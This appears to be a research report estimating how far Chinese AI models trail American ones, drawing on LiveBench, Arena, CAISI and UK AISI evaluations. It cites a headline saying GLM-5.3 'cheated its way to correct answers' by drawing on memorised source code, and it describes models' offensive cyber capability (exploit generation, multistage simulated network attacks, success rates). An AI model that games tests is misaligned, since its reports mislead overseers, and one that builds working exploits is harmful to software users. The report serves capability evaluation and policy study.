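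In the latest comparison, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 83.4. Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a real zero, so the gap can be given as a meaningful percentage, though the percentage depends on what we count. V4.1 Flash earned nearly 3% fewer points than Claude Fable 5.1 but missed 14% more (18.9 against 16.6).

A single release can change the series a lot because it compares only the best model from each country. V4.1 Flash alone halved the June figure. An American model scoring 86.3, less than three points above Fable 5.1, would restore the 6% gap without any change in Chinese capability. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote the report, cautions that such rankings shift. The two countries also look less evenly matched further down the list. V4.1 Flash was sixth in the world, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, from DeepSeek,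 Moonshot AI and Alibaba, according to ABC Color's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE.UU. en IA* (2026).

The series doesn't measure the lag in months. To estimate it, an analyst needs either the date when an American model first scored 81.1 or a trend line for American scores on LiveBench. If the best American score rises by one point a month, DeepSeek's model is a little over two months behind. If progress has slowed to a quarter of a point a month because scores are approaching the test's maximum, the same 2.3 points represent about nine months. The drop from 15% to 3% could therefore reflect faster Chinese progress, slower growth in American scores, or both.

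The gap on Arena hardly changed between March and November. V4.1 Flash joined Arena's text leaderboard in September but was outside the top 15 in November, even though several models in the top 15 had been out since before the summer. Arena and LiveBench test different things, so this doesn't refute the LiveBench result, but it makes it hard to believe that the gap has narrowed fivefold in general.

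### The case for public leaderboards

Leaderboards have some advantages over private tests and companies' own claims. LMArena published its ranking code, and Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 votes, so outsiders can repeat the calculation and dispute it. Users also write new questions every day, which makes it harder for a model to succeed by memorising old ones. Chiang and colleagues found that users' votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements, although experts had fewer chances to notice something ordinary users would miss in the models of 2024 than in later ones.

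User votes also matter commercially, because if users prefer the American answer only 56% of the time, many may choose the Chinese model when it costs less. In November 2026 Arena put the cost of a typical task at about one cent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and five cents for Gemini 4 Carbon. Lea expects Chinese companies to gain market share because of the narrower gap on LiveBench.

Vote share is probably better evidence than the ECI of how easily a Chinese product could replace an American one in everyday use. This matters for arguments about restraint because an American developer that held back a model might start losing ordinary customers while its best system was still months ahead on difficult work.

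## US government tests of general capability

CAISI is a US government centre within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump's AI Action Plan requires federal tests of China's leading models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with an American model about six months older.

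These estimates are a better measure than user votes of how models perform on long, difficult tasks, because CAISI tests such tasks directly. But most of the measured gap comes from a few hard tests, and CAISI changed its set of tests between May and July.

### How CAISI tested V4 Pro

CAISI ran nine benchmarks in five domains. It says it committed to them in advance, which would have prevented it from picking tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Two are held-out, meaning their questions are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other, ARC-AGI-2, is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI used its "semi-private" puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

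| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
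| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Elo-type score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1,260 ± 28 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hacking puzzles, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects. The science tests use expert-level questions, and the mathematics tests use problems from high-school competitions.

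CAISI calculated the overall scores by fitting the logistic formula introduced earlier, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

### From 460 points to eight months

GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points. Each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, and about 60% of those that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving.

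The gaps between the percentages in the table look smaller than 14 to 1. On PortBench, for instance, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times V4 Pro's. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and never solve another third, and V4 Pro has an even chance on the rest. V4 Pro would then score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 64%, even though the difference in ability is 460 points.

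To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, including some older ones, and plotted them by release date. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also fitted a straight trend line to each country's frontier models and found that the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

If GPT-5 was at about 800 points, the American frontier gained about 460 points in those eight months, or about 55 a month. The margin of ± 28 points on V4 Pro's score therefore equals only about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of tests can change the result by much more.

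American progress was also uneven. The top American score rose about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then another 261 by the release of GPT-5.5 in April. A developer improving at the slower rate, about 33 points a month, would need 14 months rather than eight to get from V4 Pro's level to GPT-5.5's.

### Which tests produce the gap

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond. It was within six points of GPT-5.5 on all of these tests. The mathematics tests now barely separate the models. OTIS-AIME-2025 has 30 problems, so V4 Pro's three-point deficit to GPT-5.5 is one problem.

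On three other tests GPT-5.5 is far ahead, by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so CAISI gives it as much weight as the three mathematics tests together. The three tests with wide gaps have half of the total weight. Weighting all nine benchmarks in the table equally would give them a third and would probably produce a smaller score gap.

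This choice is defensible, because a fourth mathematics test that every strong model passes would add little information. But it means the overall score gap mostly reflects differences in hacking, rewriting software and solving abstract puzzles.

The match with GPT-5 also depends on which tests we look at. CAISI (2025) published GPT-5's scores on four of the same benchmarks in an earlier evaluation, and V4 Pro beats it on all of them:

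| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports, which makes the exact differences less certain. Still, V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5 overall, so it must have done worse on other tests, most likely in cyber or on PortBench. The eight-month figure therefore seems to be an average of shorter lags in some skills and longer lags in others.

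### The earlier state

The December report was about Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI had released on 6 November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. The report does not give its lag behind American models in months.

The model was already close to the American frontier in knowledge and mathematics. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, half a point below GPT-5, and 93% on SMT 2025, slightly above it. But it solved only 40% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, against 63% for GPT-5 and 67% for Anthropic's Opus 4.

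Opus 4, released in May 2025, beat Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-Bench Verified and on both of the report's cyber tests, so the Chinese model trailed by at least five months on this kind of work. On competition mathematics, it roughly matched GPT-5, which was then three months old. Its results were thus uneven, as V4 Pro's later were.

### Why DeepSeek's own tests implied two months

DeepSeek's technical report compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, according to CAISI. Those models were about two months old when V4 Pro came out. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, longer than its own benchmark results suggested.

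The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro looks roughly level with the American frontier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but CAISI found it behind on several that DeepSeek left out, including PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek's selection needn't have been deceptive, since developers usually report well-known public tests, and strong models get similarly high scores on many of those.

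Contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data, is another possible explanation. V4 Pro's software results seem at first to fit it. The model scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on the private PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%.

But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell from 73% to 41%, just as steeply as V4 Pro. The drop is therefore not unique to Chinese training methods, and PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones. V4 Pro's widest gap was also on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond. Contamination may have raised some of V4 Pro's scores, but these results can be explained without it.

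Test settings matter too, though probably less. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, and checked for errors by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. That is good evidence that the model was working properly on question-and-answer tests, but it doesn't show that CAISI's set-up brought out the model's best work on long programming tasks.

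In its later test of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to format its answers to mathematics problems. Without this prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. An effect of that size could reverse the order of the models on any of the mathematics tests, but it is much too small to close the 34-point gap on PortBench.

Z.ai had also rated its model more highly than CAISI did. It called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6 in the May report. On SWE-Bench Verified, the public test, it was 12 points behind Opus 4.8.

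### GLM-5.2 and the fall to six months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. The lag had been about eight months in April, when the best Chinese model CAISI had tested was at the level of an American model from August 2025. It shrank because Chinese models covered four months of American progress in about two months.

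A single release had therefore cut the estimate by a quarter. Someone who treated the lag as a safety margin might have thought in May that a seven-month slowdown was safe, but by July would have had to reject it on the same reasoning.

The fall is less solid than it looks, because GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored almost the same on every test outside cyber:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Best American score in the July report |
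|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.7 |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 98.7 |

GLM-5.2 is slightly ahead on five of these tests and V4 Pro on two, but all the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Any real improvement must have come mostly from cybersecurity, where GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model only four months older.

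CAISI had also changed the suite. The July results omit ARC-AGI-2, so they no longer cover abstract reasoning, and they add ExploitBench, which tests how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks. If CAISI still weighted each domain equally, cyber now counted for a quarter of the total instead of a fifth. Dropping ARC-AGI-2 could have moved the lag in either direction, because V4 Pro's large deficit on that test was against GPT-5.5, not the older models that determine the lag. The two-month fall in the lag is therefore less certain than either estimate.

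The May chart covered publicly released models, but the July results include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. It has the highest score on four of the seven tests in the table. Including it widens the score gap with the best American models but doesn't affect the match with GPT-5.2.

CAISI's newer figures concern cyber skill. In preliminary tests with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. In October, Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* reported that NIST had put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 around four months behind leading American systems and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 was already about four months behind on cyber, so the new figure does not show a further fall in the general lag from six months to four.

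### Objections to CAISI's tests

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which gives some readers reason to distrust it. The department restricts the sale of advanced chips to China and has Z.ai on its Entity List of companies subject to trade restrictions. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the centre probably has its own political agenda.

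Such an agenda could favour either result, because a large lead suggests American policy is working, while a small one helps officials who want tougher measures. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited NIST's finding on GLM-5.3 while arguing that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in areas such as cyber.

CAISI's estimates of the lag are mostly no longer than those of other evaluators, which suggests that it isn't exaggerating. Its six months for GLM-5.2 is close to the 6.9 months on Epoch AI's scores, though well above the 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. On cyber, CAISI's match puts GLM-5.2 four months behind, while UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to seven months. For GLM-5.3, NIST's figure of around four months is shorter than the six to seven months in Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models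 are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Another objection is that outsiders can't check private tests. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian article on the V4 Pro evaluation, says that nobody can reproduce the results and that the gap is widest on the two private benchmarks. But its example, CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has the widest gap of all, is public, and anyone with enough computing power can download V4 Pro and run the test on it. CAISI's 32% score for V4 Pro on this test is less reliable than it looks, however, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the score from those.

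ARC-AGI-2 comes from an independent foundation, so PortBench is the only one of the nine tests for which readers have to rely on CAISI alone. Publishing its tasks would let others check the scores, but developers could then train on them. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of PortBench, but the July assessment describes it in only two sentences. A fuller account of how CAISI chose and scored the programs would address part of the objection without revealing the tasks.

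The Russian article also criticises CAISI for comparing V4 Pro's cost with only one American model's, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI had excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. The criticism has some merit for the price comparison, in which V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, but it doesn't apply to the eight-month lag.

The token limits and simple scaffolding are a more serious weakness. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and CAISI gave every model the same simple version. It set a limit of one million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, counting output tokens in full and input tokens for much less. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices.

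Equal token limits are fair in one sense, since every model gets the same room to work. But a model that reasons at greater length will reach its limit sooner, and a developer's own scaffold may suit its model better. The limits also don't account for price. A user with a fixed budget could let a cheap model work longer or make several attempts. CAISI's results therefore apply to one set of conditions, and the lag could be shorter for a customer who tunes the set-up to V4 Pro.

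### Is the gap widening?

In the text of its evaluation, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, not that the gap is widening. The two trend lines on its chart from May give the impression of a widening gap, and The Decoder takes the chart as a claim to that effect. It contrasts the chart with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed fairly steady.

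If the American line is steeper, both the score gap and the lag will grow for as long as the lines continue. For example, if American models gained 50 points a month and Chinese models gained 40, the score gap would grow by 10 points a month and the lag by about two and a half months a year. But each line goes only through models that set a national record, and China has had few of those, so one strong release can noticeably change the slope of its line. GLM-5.2 came out only weeks after CAISI published the chart.

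The score gap widened in spring 2026. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro was 199 points behind Opus 4.6 but 460 behind GPT-5.5, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6. An index that averages percentages could easily understate such a jump when models score near the top of a test, so both charts can be right even though they look different.

By November, the Artificial Analysis index showed a much wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. That is a difference of 18 points, whereas in June the best American model had led GLM-5.2 by nine. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests it had added, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up. We can't tell from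 these scores how much of the increase is real.

Tom's Hardware also suggests that the lag could reach nine months, a forecast that assumes new American defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers. The article supports this with Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. It presents that estimate as a gap in general intelligence, although Barry measured cyber skill.

Epoch AI's general index is better suited to finding a trend. Under its written rule, Chinese models' lag at release stayed between five and six months from December 2025 to May 2026 and then shrank with Kimi K3, so it was not growing, at least up to July.

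## Tests of cyber skill and long tasks

Arguments about restraint often rest on fear of one ability, such as breaking into power grids or automating AI research, and the lag in that ability can differ from the lag on a general index. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyber skill. If Chinese developers kept up their pace during a five-month American slowdown, the United States would keep its overall lead but lose its lead in cyber skill.

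Several evaluators have measured how far Chinese models trail American ones in cyber skill, and most of their figures fall between four and seven months. There is less evidence on long tasks, but it suggests a longer lag than on short ones.

### The British study of July 2026

The most detailed study is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar skill.

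The institute used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit a technically trained person with little security experience, and the eight hardest normally require an expert with ten years in the field. A model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

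The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the cyber range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months.

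On the range, V4 Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months, which is longer than the headline figure of 4 to 7 months. It did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was already below the cyber frontier when it came out.

AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. A poor result on a range is also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The reason makes little difference to an attacker, but it matters a lot to anyone estimating how quickly Z.ai could fix the problem.

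Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months in the institute's internal tests, so the lag seems to have shrunk. The study warns against drawing conclusions about any other ability and declines to predict whether open models would reproduce the April 2026 jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, one of the largest the institute had seen.

These lags also mean that the trailing models can handle only shorter tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the cyber time horizon of frontier models at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the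 leader can (2^(−4/4.7)), and a model seven months behind, about 36% as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin, so the same lag may now mean a larger difference in task length.

### Kimi K3: third in the world, far behind on exploits

A week after Kimi K3's release in July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint preliminary assessment of its cyber skill. They tested the model on the same cyber range and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The exact ExploitBench scores appear in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

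| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model reached the most severe level of attack | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The assessment doesn't convert these scores into months, but other results allow a rough estimate. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2, which CAISI had placed level with Opus 4.6 from February, so Kimi K3 was probably no more than about five months behind. It also scored well below the 41% that GPT-5.5, by then nearly three months old, got in CAISI's run of ExploitBench. The lag in exploit development was therefore roughly three to five months. The two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in CAISI's run and 24% in the joint assessment.

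Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the ECI at release, so, measured in months, it may have been no further behind in cyber than in general. The score gap on ExploitBench is large because American models had improved so quickly. In early July CAISI reported 57% for Mythos Preview, and by the end of the month the leading American models averaged 76%.

Kimi K3 could still rank third on the Artificial Analysis index that month because a weakness in one skill hardly affects such a ranking. Suppose an index averages ten tests, and a model matches the leader on nine but scores 32% against the leader's 76% on the tenth. Its average will be only 4.4 points lower, so it will still rank second if the next model is five points behind the leader.

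The Decoder suggests distillation as a further reason. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive cyber work, so training on Claude's answers would provide many examples of programming but few of exploits. This would produce the observed pattern, but putting less effort into exploit training would too, so the scores can't confirm the accusation.

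Kimi K3's results on the range are more worrying than its average suggests. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had managed three in the spring, and the best closed models have since managed six or seven. A 10% success rate is poor for a product, but an attacker who can keep trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices them. Going unnoticed is a big assumption, because the range has no active defenders and doesn't penalize setting off an alarm.

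### GLM-5.3 and the April jump

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so any gain came from further training, not a larger model.

GLM-5.3 showed a considerable gain in cyber skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for limits on such models, so its results call for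 some caution, but NIST's estimate of a gap of around four months for GLM-5.3 is consistent with them. If both are right, a Chinese developer reproduced much of the April jump in about four months.

Other tests are less favourable to GLM-5.3. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Barry finds it level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Part of the difference could come from the date from which the gap is counted. Counting back six months from mid-October, when Epoch AI published this figure, gives April, and so does counting back four months from Z.ai's release of the model. The rest probably comes from the choice of tests.

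Irregular, a security research firm, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks, each with many dependent stages. The model completed three at least once, the firm's best result for any open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that GLM-5.3 followed a progression that Irregular had first seen in GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.3's lag on multistage attacks is eight months if it has only reached the start of that progression, and shorter if it has got further.

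When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined. This memory sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made. Closed models do the same, so this doesn't necessarily favour China. But a newer model may have seen more of the relevant code than an older one, so memory could make the lag look shorter than it is on the many cyber tests that use public software.

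A model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This kind of danger begins when a model first becomes capable enough, and a later American lead doesn't remove it.

### Do the test conditions hold Chinese models back?

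Some users object that Kimi K3 needs many tokens and probably hit the 100-million-token limit while it was still making progress on the range. Token limits do affect results. When Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's cyber time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

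A higher token limit shortens the lag only if it helps Chinese models more than the American models they are compared with, and on the narrow tasks it doesn't seem to. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro still matched the same American models. The study reports no such check for the range, so the objection is stronger there. But GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model.

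The objection is stronger when runs are compared by price. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could give GLM-5.2 about 185 million tokens or run V4 Pro about 70 times, though extra tokens are of little use to a model that is stuck.

AISI also acknowledges that its set-up probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it didn't look for the prompts and tools that would get the best results from them. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot AI hadn't yet published the model's weights, and because of peculiarities in its hosting they could run only some of their tests. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

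The American models also had an advantage, because the evaluators switched off the safeguards that normally block offensive cyber requests. That is the right choice for comparing what the two countries can build, but it overstates the gap between the models the public can use. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, while ordinary customers of American companies get models with the safeguards on.

These objections suggest the true lag is somewhat shorter than the measured one, perhaps by a month or two on the ranges. But they can't plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 20 successes on the hardest part of ExploitBench.

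### Long tasks and real work

Long tasks matter to the argument about restraint because much of the work that could give one country a lasting advantage, above all AI research, takes people days or weeks. A model that answers hard questions well may still fail at a project that long.

Time horizons are the most direct measure. METR developed the method for software tasks, and Lyptus applied it to cyber work with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind. Lyptus also found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so GLM-5's horizon was about half as long, or roughly an hour and a half.

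That figure covers only cyber work. A similar lag on ordinary software tasks would mean a larger difference in task length, because METR estimates a shorter doubling time for them, 4.2 months. A model 5.7 months behind would then handle software tasks about 40% as long as those the leading model can handle.

CAISI's program-rewriting test, PortBench, is closer to everyday engineering. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber but scored well below it on PortBench, so its lag on this kind of work was longer than four months. The exact lag depends on when an American model first reached GLM-5.2's score.

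Part of that longer lag may come from PortBench being private. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. Its method gives fairly long lags because it counts the full time until an American result was matched, even if the matching model far exceeded that result. The same method was used for public and private tests, so it can't explain the difference between them. Some of the apparent differences in lag between abilities may therefore come from whether developers could prepare for the tests.

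Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis are more impressed by the Chinese models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue soar. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because Anthropic's customers were already paying for that work before either Chinese model existed, and the newest American models can do more.

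Scores are available for other kinds of office work, but we can't yet calculate a lag from them. WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 1,524 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of real work tasks. To convert that score into a lag in months, we would need to know when an American model first reached it. It would help most to have a lag for research projects lasting days, measured on the models of late 2026. PortBench and the cyber ranges are only rough substitutes.

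Skill in biology also matters to arguments about danger, but the evidence on it is vague. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, in the words of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The lag also varies across harmless abilities. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, open-weight models trail by about seven months, compared with an average of four months on its general index. The best score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a seven-month lag means a large difference in performance.

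The table lists the lags by ability. The two marked "from scores" are estimates from the published results, and the evaluators did not state them in months.

| Ability | Model | Lag | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI | July 2026 |
| Narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months | AISI | July 2026 |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI | July 2026 |
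| Simulated network attack | DeepSeek V4 Pro | More than 7 months | AISI | July 2026 |
| Cyber skill overall | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months | CAISI | July 2026 |
| Exploit development | Kimi K3 | About 3 to 5 months (from scores) | UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 |
| Cyber skill overall | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | NIST, in The Straits Times | September 2026 |
| Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry | October 2026 |
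| Length of cyber tasks | GLM-5 | 5.7 months | Lyptus, in The Decoder | 2026 |
| Rewriting whole programs | GLM-5.2 | More than 4 months (from scores) | CAISI | July 2026 |
| Biology tasks | GLM-5.2 | "A few months" | SaferAI, in The Next Web | 2026 |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI | September 2026 |
| General capability | Open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI | May 2026 |

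## Estimates from computing power, copying and unreleased models

The lags measured so far count from public release, so they leave out the time a finished model spends inside the company. They also don't explain why China is about six months behind.

Counting from when models are completed, rather than released, would probably add a month or two to the American lead. Calculations based on computing power suggest that Chinese developers would be roughly a year behind if they couldn't train on the outputs of American models. In late 2026 one major Chinese release was running late, but a nine-month lag was still a forecast.

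### Models that developers hold back

Release dates accurately measure the lag in development only if developers in both countries wait equally long to release finished models. If an American company tests a model for three months before release and a Chinese company tests its model for one month, the lag in development is two months longer than the lag between their releases.

According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. The article therefore adds two months to the American lead, a figure based on the author's personal estimate.

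There is little dated evidence to check this against. The best example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company's employees could use from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. scaling01, who reports these dates, cautions that the February version may not have been the one Anthropic later described. The April launch was also restricted, and ordinary customers first got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. scaling01 places that model within about a point of Mythos Preview on the ECI. By that count, the public got this level of capability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

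The evidence on the Chinese side is only a planned schedule. Z.ai was still training its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in late November and had hoped to finish and release it by the end of the year, according to a source cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That schedule would have left at most about five weeks between the end of training and release.

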